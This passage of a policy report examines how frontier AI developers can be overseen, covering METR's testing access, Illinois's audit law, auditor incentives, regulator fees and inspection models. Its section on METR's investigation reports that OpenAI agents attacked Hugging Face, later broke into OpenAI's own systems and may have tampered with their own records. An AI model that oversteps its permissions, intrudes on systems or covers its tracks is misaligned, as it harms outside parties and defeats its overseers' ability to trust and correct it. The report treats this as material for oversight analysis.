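Access usually comes with a secrecy agreement. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers on a project may know which developer's model they are testing, and they use codenames for it (METR, 2026).

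The developer may also have a say in what the tester publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight."

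After an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, METR employee Lucas Sato listed some of what readers had not seen, including details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. None of this sounds like an alarming finding that OpenAI wanted to hide, but readers have only METR's account to rely on.

A contract gives an invited tester permission to attack a model, but an uninvited researcher who does the same may break the developer's terms of use and risk a ban or a lawsuit. Some tests have to be done uninvited. For example, to find out whether a developer notices criminals who split a harmful job among several accounts, a tester has to use ordinary accounts that the developer doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. Contracts can also move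 some of the legal risk to the developer, as some of Anthropic's do.

### What METR could see inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices. They planned to stay for two days but stayed for six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually deep access. The researchers read messages between the agents, questioned nine OpenAI employees and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

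OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, so they could not tell what else the agents had been doing. When they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

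METR's investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away even from its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used AI for much of the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the agents under investigation. METR acknowledges that its AI assistants were often unreliable and that it may have missed cases where agents tampered with their own records.

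OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed not to examine three questions that a regulator would want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

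OpenAI could remove any private information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. But OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the terms, and METR could say at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text pointed out.

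### Laws that will create demand

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI do not require outside verification. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins notes that they do not have to be audited. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

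The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Much of what the law requires concerns a safety framework that the developer writes itself. An auditor could therefore find that the developer faithfully followed a weak framework.

The Illinois law gives auditors stronger access than today's voluntary arrangements do. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The fee cannot depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, much as employers do under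 New York City's hiring law. These rules don't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor after a critical report.

The public will see only a "high-level summary," which the developer must post within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted version. An Illinois official who wants to check whether a summary is fair may have to go to court.

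The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing to continue after a model's release. Brundage and colleagues note that this requirement applies only if the developer can find qualified testers. The exception is sensible while testers are so scarce, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered too little time or access. The AI Office will need to see what the developer offered before it accepts that no one was available.

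The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the American testing center license and oversee auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations." Transformer reports that developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The sponsors had not introduced the bill by the summer of 2026. Most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

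### Are there enough auditors, and who would check them?

Apollo's pilot suggests that a deep audit takes roughly two person-years, assuming all six evaluators worked full-time for four months. Ten such audits a year would take 20 person-years, which the existing auditors could probably manage. But Apollo specializes in testing for deception, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Covering all four in the same depth at ten companies would take about 80 person-years. METR and Apollo together had at most about 70 people by the study's estimates, and some of them do other work.

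Illinois may not require such a deep audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from limited audits that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception. They think auditors could soon cover most leading developers at the lower levels. The top two levels are not yet feasible for anyone. So even an auditor with no ties to a developer can't currently promise that the developer hasn't deceived it.

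The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have technical expertise in AI safety. Accountants have detailed standards, but AI auditors have only begun to write theirs. Testers use different methods and often don't state what would count as failing. A developer could therefore choose the auditor with the easiest test and still claim that the audit followed an accepted practice.

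In December 2025, METR, AVERI and six other organizations set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards. Its members know the work best, but they would be writing rules for themselves. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the nonprofit board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. This body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

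Such a board would also have to hire experts from the same few hundred people. It would need far fewer than the auditors do, because it could recheck a sample of audits instead of repeating every one. To recheck even a sample, it would need the unredacted reports that Illinois doesn't expressly let its own agencies see.

Government-funded research centers could provide some auditors who don't rely on developers' fees, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the US government's classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities use centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they would depend on the government for their income, and the White House has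 already intervened in the American testing center's leadership and publications.

### Do auditors soften their findings?

Critics of paid auditing argue that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. Defenders answer that an auditor's business depends on its credibility, so getting caught covering up a client's problems even once could ruin it. The strength of this defense depends on how many clients the auditor has and how likely it is to get caught.

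Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth $6 million over the next three years. It finds a serious problem at one of them and expects to lose that client if it publishes. If it hides the problem and someone later finds out, it loses all five clients, worth $30 million. Hiding the problem pays if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent, since 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million. With 20 clients, the threshold falls to 5 percent. An auditor with only one client loses no more by being caught than by publishing, so concern for its reputation gives it no financial reason to be honest.

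AI auditing looks more like the cases where auditors have few clients, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Exposure also seems unlikely when nobody outside the developer and the auditor can read the full report. Unlike in the example, however, auditors don't always lose a client when they criticize it.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a harsh review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR said the evidence did not adequately support this claim, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no." METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since. In September, Anthropic worked with METR again on an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

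Anthropic's response is encouraging, but METR had taken no fee and had ample other funding, so its candor is weak evidence of how a firm that depends on developers' fees would behave. Anthropic may also have found the criticism easier to accept because METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion.

METR has also given the clearest evidence of pressure. Although it had refused payment, it wrote in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack that it relies on good relations with developers. Its researchers knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR said that these concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but that it stood by its substantive conclusions.

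METR has its own funding but no right to further access. Under the Illinois law, auditors will have a legal right to the material they need, so they can criticize a developer without losing access halfway through an audit, but they will depend on the developer for their fee. An auditor with both guaranteed access and an income the developer doesn't control would be more independent than either.

Professional rules can remove some conflicts of interest even if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of auditors' financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. But they found little evidence about which way of paying auditors works best, and they recommend research rather than a particular payment model. Other industries have run experiments on auditors' pay,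 but the evidence within AI still comes mainly from what a few testers have disclosed about themselves.

Disclosure helps readers only if it covers the contract terms as well as the funding. METR usefully warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions. Most testers' contracts are confidential, so readers of other reports usually can't tell whether the developer had the same power. Regulators could require auditors to state in every published audit who chose them, how long they had, what they asked to see but didn't get, and who could change the text, none of which would reveal how a model works.

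## Do industry fees and higher pay give regulators more capacity?

An auditor that depends on developers' fees can lose a client by criticizing it. An industry fee, which all regulated firms must pay to fund their own regulation, gives an overseer safer income because firms can't switch to a different regulator. American drug companies have paid such fees to their regulator, the FDA, since 1992, so there is a long record of what the fees have funded.

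### Drug fees and review deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the FDA charges drug companies fees to fund reviews of their products. In exchange, it commits to deadlines, which the health secretary sends to Congress in a letter. The goal for 1997 was to finish 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months, and by 2002 the limit was ten months.

Drug review staffing grew from 1,277 staff-years in 1992 to 2,346 in 2000, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For drugs that promised a significant advantage over existing treatments, it fell from 21 months to 6.

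The extra staff may have done more to speed up approvals than the fees themselves. Researchers at Michigan and Harvard found that the fee program had no effect of its own on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). If more reviewers made the difference, Congress could presumably have achieved the same speed by funding them with tax money, though it had not done so before 1992.

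Outside drug review, the FDA shrank. The act lets the agency collect fees only if it keeps spending a minimum amount of public money on drug review, a condition meant to stop Congress from replacing tax money with fees. Missing the minimum would have forced the FDA to lay off reviewers, so it spent more than that every year from 1993 to 2001, by as much as 23 percent. Congress also gave the agency too little to cover staff pay raises. The FDA covered the raises and the extra spending on drug review by cutting its other programs. Staff for everything else, including food safety and medical devices, fell from 7,736 to 6,571 between 1992 and 2000, while the agency's total staff hardly changed.

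The deadlines also affected how reviews ended. The FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix, without approving or rejecting the drug. The share of standard applications that it approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001. The agency and the industry acknowledged that the deadlines were adding rounds of review. An AI regulator with a deadline for assessing each new model could easily meet it the same way, by sending the developer more questions on the last day.

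Industry fees paid for 7 percent of FDA's drug-review program in 1993. By fiscal 2025 they paid for 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency has added fees for medical devices, tobacco and other products. In fiscal 2026, fees of all kinds make up $3.6 billion of its $7.1 billion budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

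### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn examined whether the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Of the drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14 percent later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. Among drugs approved at other times, 3 percent did.

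The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the agency's own records also lacked many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures of 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others.

Those percentages come to about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but if four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the comparison would be 10 percent against 5 percent, which could plausibly be chance. The drugs whose reviews ran up to the deadline may also have been riskier to begin with, although the comparison group included some that took even longer.

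Raw withdrawal rates are inconclusive. GAO found that 3.10 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the act later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. The FDA said this was not a real increase.

Carpenter's result is still a good reason to be careful with fixed deadlines for AI models, because a regulator may learn the most from tests it runs late in a review. A deadline that moves when a tester finds something unexpected would be safer. The FDA is considering a limited version of this, a single three-month extension while a company deals with problems that inspectors found at its plant, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

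### What drug companies get to decide

The fee program must be renewed every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA can't easily walk away from these talks because the current program expires in September 2027, and without a new law the agency would lose the source of three-quarters of its drug-review money.

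Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that industry representatives told a conference the latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. The seventh of these, in May, lasted half an hour and included confirmation that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

Companies have used the renewal talks to get services they value. The 1997 renewal added deadlines for the FDA to meet with companies that were still developing a drug. FDA staff estimated that one comprehensive meeting takes between 125 and 545 hours of their time, and in 2001 the agency scheduled 1,361 meetings of all sizes. The fee program originally did not pay for any work after a drug's approval. The 2002 renewal was the first to let the FDA spend a substantial sum, about $71 million over five years, on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

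But companies can't buy an approval. They owe the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA decides, and the money goes into a common pool. Annual charges on drugs already on the market supply 80 percent of the target revenue. The Michigan and Harvard researchers also rejected the claim that fees led the FDA to favor larger companies.

The industry therefore mostly influences how staff spend their time. This is a milder problem than an auditor's dependence on a few clients, but an AI regulator could end up answering developers' questions promptly with no staff free to inspect the developers. A legislature could prevent this by making the fee permanent and by letting developers comment on the regulator's priorities but not negotiate them.

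### Higher pay for financial regulators

Fee income doesn't help an agency much if civil service rules stop it from paying what experts can earn elsewhere. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress exempted the main US bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scales. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, stayed on those scales for another 13 years.

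By 2001 the SEC had 280 unfilled positions, and its former acting chairman spoke of a staffing crisis. SEC officials blamed salaries, which were lower than those at other financial regulators and in the private sector. GAO (2001) warned that the agency's culture and personnel practices might also be driving people away. A law signed in January 2002 let the SEC match the pay of federal bank examiners, which was well above the normal scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*.

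The same law cut the fees that the SEC collects on securities transactions and filings. The fees had brought in several times the agency's budget, and the surplus went to the Treasury. So an industry can pay high fees without the money going to its regulator.

Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004) reports that the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners were happier with their pay and jobs when GAO surveyed them again after three years. This is encouraging but weak evidence on retention, because the stock market boom had ended in the meantime and private employers were probably making fewer attractive offers.

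The evidence is better on how financial regulators respond to performance pay, which replaces nearly automatic raises with raises based on merit. Nine American financial agencies adopted it at different times between 1981 and 2006. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) uses the payroll records of 30,000 employees to compare each agency that had just switched with others that had not yet switched.

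Voluntary departures rose by between 43 and 57 percent, but the number of new regulatory documents each employee worked on also rose, by 75 percent. Chen and colleagues think the two results are connected, because people who worked harder had more to show other employers. Regulators who left after the change started their next jobs on salaries at least 53 percent higher than those of comparable people leaving other agencies.

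The employees most likely to stay were those who had taken a large pay cut to join the government. That should reassure AI institutes, which can't match developers' salaries even with extra payments like the British institute's technical allowance. But an institute that already loses people to developers should be wary of adding bonuses. A count of documents also doesn't show whether the rules were good.

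The prospect of promotion can also motivate staff. Kalmenovitz (2021), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied every SEC enforcement lawyer from 2002 to 2017. Offices with larger pay gaps between one grade and the next filed more enforcement actions, and so did lawyers who stood to gain more from promotion. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalmenovitz (2020) acknowledged that it is hard to show cause and effect because the pay gaps were not assigned at random.

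### Staff who leave for industry

Evidence from finance gives some reassurance about the common worry that regulators who want industry jobs will go easy on the industry. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally been tougher. For example, their cases were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. The most likely explanation is that law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win.

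The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, but it covers only cases that reached court. JD Supra's *Breaking study confirms what I think* points out that the earlier stages of enforcement are more extensive and much less public. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favor could quietly drop an investigation during those stages.

Shive and Forster found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) that financial firms became less risky, by both market and accounting measures, after hiring a former regulator as an executive. This suggests that firms want regulators' expertise and not just their contacts, but it could also mean that firms hire former regulators when they have already decided to take fewer risks. Either way, the agency has to replace the person who left.

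These results may not carry over to AI. An SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, which defend the companies under investigation but are not the targets. Someone who tests advanced models has only a handful of likely private employers, and most of them are the companies whose models need testing. A short ban on working for a company whose model the tester has just evaluated therefore seems sensible, but a long ban on joining any developer would probably hurt an institute's recruitment more than it helped its independence.

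### What enforcement money brings in

Agencies can rarely tell how much good an extra dollar of funding would do, but tax agencies are an exception. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) uses the US tax agency's internal records to compare the cost of audits with the revenue they raised.

Boning and colleagues found that an average dollar spent on tax audits initially brought in $2.17. Audits of rich taxpayers cost more but returned more per dollar, reaching about $6.30 for the top 0.1 percent. The researchers used a 40 percent fall in audits between tax years 2010 and 2014 to estimate what one more audit would raise, and used randomly assigned audits to see how people behaved afterward. Audited taxpayers paid more tax for years, which added at least three times the initial amount. Including this later revenue, an extra dollar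 spent on auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes raised more than $12, compared with about $5 for someone in the bottom half.

The estimate applies to a modest increase from the audit levels of the early 2010s, and the return would probably fall if the agency expanded a lot. It also covers individual taxpayers, not large corporations with teams of lawyers. But it leaves out people who pay more because they hear about someone else's audit.

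AI oversight is unlikely to pay for itself in this way, because a regulator that persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model brings in no revenue, whereas a tax auditor collects money that someone already owes. The penalties under California's SB 53 are too small to make much difference. The evidence from tax audits is more useful for deciding whom to check. Checking the richest targets can be worth the higher cost, and most of the benefit may come from how they behave afterward.

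Congress may cut an agency's budget even when the agency brings in much more than it spends. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service almost $80 billion over ten years, much of it for enforcement, and has since taken back more than half. A regulator whose work brings in no revenue can expect even less protection from cuts, which is the main argument for funding it through industry fees outside the annual budget process.

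### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It estimates the cost for the coming year and divides it among the services by their average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit from the previous financial year. The first round raised about €45 million.

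Meta made a profit of about $23 billion in 2022, so the cap limited its fee to about €11 million, the amount it expected to pay for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to cover a disproportionate share. The same rule would work poorly for AI, because a developer can have billions in revenue and still lose money.

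Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and on September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The method belonged in a delegated act because it was an essential part of the fee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court issued ruling annulling European Commission’s decision setting Meta’s supervisory fee* (2025). The Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act before it takes effect.

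Meta and TikTok gained little money from winning their challenges to the DSA fees. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and kept the existing fees in force for at most 12 months after the judgments became final, while the Commission corrected its procedure. *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reported that the judges did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside data to count users. A new method could therefore lead to another lawsuit. TikTok said it would closely follow the new delegated act.

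The Commission had to defend Meta's fee in court, even though the sum was trivial for Meta. Lawmakers can make such challenges less likely by writing the whole formula into the law and basing it on a figure that is hard to dispute. For AI developers, revenue would work better than user numbers because accountants already audit it.

The fees in this section differ in who controls them:

| Fee | Who sets the total | Deadlines for the regulator | Companies' say in priorities |
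|---|---|---|---|
| US drug fees | Congress, after the FDA and industry negotiate | Yes | They negotiate goals every five years |
| US securities fees | Congress, which sets the SEC's budget separately | None | No formal role |
| EU platform fee | The Commission, from its estimated costs | None | No formal role |

The EU's arrangement looks like the best starting point for AI. The fees are based on the cost of the work, and companies are promised nothing in return. Its weakness is that the Commission estimates its own costs, so someone else should check the estimates. The charge on developers in New York's RAISE Act is similar to the EU's.

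Developers could easily afford such a fee. IFP thinks the American testing center needs $84 million a year, which is about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in during the third quarter of 2026.

Turning the fee money into staff is harder. According to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), the Trump administration eliminated about 3,500 FDA positions in 2025, nearly a fifth of the workforce, even though fees paid for much of the agency's work. The drug-review program still recorded slightly more staff-years than in 2024, but that measure counts paid leave as work. The FDA's main drug center had also created four reviewer posts, to be funded by a fee increase, to handle a growing workload, but it had filled only one by the end of the fiscal year.

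## Does it help to place inspectors inside firms, or to let firms inspect themselves?

A regulator with money for experts still has to decide where they will work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes employees of aircraft makers to do much of its checking. Both agencies are trying to keep up with companies that know their own equipment far better than any official could.

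### Inspectors at nuclear plants

In 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They read the operators' logs, watch repairs and tests, and listen to employees' safety concerns. A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, gives them "immediate unfettered access," equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The plant must also give them an office.

Resident inspectors report to managers in a regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who should talk to them several times a week. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, they spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity every year. The NRC also discourages them from socializing with plant employees.

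From 1997, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let an inspector stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that guidance from 2024 allowed exceptions while other guidance still set a strict limit. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because the agency was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their planned staffing that year (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*). The agency's staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity, but the shortage still weakened a rule meant to keep inspectors independent.

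The NRC is also cutting back on inspection. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes changes that reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent, though each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The agency says plants have become safer and some inspections rarely found anything. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the plants will also lead their own security drills while the NRC observes. One NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." But serious accidents are too rare for accident records to show how much the residents contribute.

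### Examiners at the largest banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) uses much larger teams. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) counted about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in March 2018, or 36 per bank. Some teams worked inside the banks and others in OCC offices. The law requires a full on-site examination at least once every 12 months.

In 2013 outside reviewers urged the OCC to move long-serving examiners out of the banks and into shared offices. They thought examiners could become isolated at a single bank and miss problems shared by several banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. In response, the OCC planned to reduce the number of resident examiners and rotate the rest every five years, American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks* reported.

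GAO reported that the head of each team had to change banks every five years, but the team leads below them could stay in one post for ten years, then take another post at the same bank for ten more. GAO also found that teams didn't have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents. If an examiner had been lenient with a bank, a later reviewer would have had trouble discovering it. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

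Each team's head answers to senior officials at the OCC, not to the bank. Since October 2025, the official who oversees the largest banks has reported directly to the Comptroller, according to the OCC. These rules resemble the NRC's, but banks fail often enough for researchers to measure what supervision achieves.

### When a supervisor lost its staff

It is hard to measure whether supervision makes banks safer, because supervisors spend more time on risky banks. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Manela, 2018) adds that a bad economy can make banks riskier and reduce supervision at the same time. Researchers therefore need a case where supervision changed for a reason unrelated to the banks' risk.

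*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a loss of supervisors in the savings and loan industry, whose members took deposits and mostly made home loans. Until September 1983, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings banks in five states. The office then moved to Dallas, mainly for better transport connections. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 savings banks to cover between them.

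A separate group of federal examiners, who checked the banks' accounts, lost fewer staff, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per bank fell by 28 percent, and many became visits of less than a day. The shortage lasted until early 1986, when other regions lent 250 people for a six-week inspection campaign.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in risk at savings banks in the five states with the change elsewhere. If risky loans had risen by six percentage points in the five states and two points elsewhere, for example, they would have attributed four points to the loss of supervision. They looked only at federally chartered savings banks, which all had to follow the same rules.

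In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the loss of supervision raised risky property investments by 3.5 to 5 percent of a bank's assets on average. The effect passed 7 percent by the end of 1985 and stopped growing once the borrowed staff arrived. The affected banks also grew 15 to 21 percent more than others. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose slightly relative to their assets, but only because they relied more on accounting tricks. Without these, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

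The extra risk raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30 percent. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that this meant roughly 24 more failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion, or around $146 million for each employee who resigned. Failures were also more expensive in the affected states, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent banks. Savings banks that failed in those states were about three times as likely as failed savings banks elsewhere to have been short of required capital a year earlier.

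Kandrac and Schlusche also found the effect when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri. Both states produced little oil, so this is evidence against the main alternative explanation, the importance of the oil industry in Texas and Louisiana. Similar commercial banks in the five states had a different supervisor, and they showed no such increase in risk.

The failure estimate is less certain than the estimate for risky investments because Kandrac and Schlusche calculated it from how the same kinds of risk had affected savings banks in other regions. The count of 24 also seems to assume that state-chartered banks reacted like the roughly 170 federally chartered ones. The study covers one region that lost nearly all its supervisors just after Congress had let savings banks make riskier loans. It gives strong evidence that supervision can prevent harm, but it can't show what a regulator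 would gain by going from 30 inspectors to 40.

### Banks that get extra attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) comes closer to answering that question. The US Federal Reserve divides its supervision among 12 districts whose boundaries date from the 1910s, and supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in their own district. The fourth-largest bank in a district with few large banks may therefore get far more attention than a bank of the same size that is only the fifteenth-largest in another district.

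Hirtle and colleagues confirmed this in a 2019 version of the paper, using supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. Banks in roughly the top five of their district got more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

The share of loans that were bad was 15 to 25 percent lower at the top-ranked banks. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility, which reduced default risk by as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of assets would. The closely watched banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or make less profit.

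The biggest banks in a district may also be safer for other reasons, such as weaker competition. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for these reasons but couldn't rule them out. They also couldn't observe the quality of supervision or tell which of the supervisors' actions helped. The very largest banks dropped out of the comparison because no lower-ranked bank was big enough to match them. Those banks are the closest to OpenAI or Anthropic in resources, so the study is least informative about the firms that are most important for AI oversight.

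### How Boeing came to check the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades because it can't employ enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft. It used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported directly to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

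The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change to MCAS. Some FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

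Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS reacted to false sensor readings. The crashes killed 346 people.

An international team of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The team also found that the FAA's Boeing office had too few experienced engineers and that some Boeing employees doing the agency's work were under undue pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who did this work reported undue pressure.

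A House committee investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for MAX pilots. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

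A staff shortage doesn't fully explain the FAA's failures, though more engineers might have caught the problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists on other safety questions, including how well the MAX protected its rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

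### What changed after 2020

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and it can fine company supervisors who interfere with those employees' work. It can't delegate decisions about new safety-critical features until it has checked the company's assumptions, including those about how quickly pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems like MCAS.

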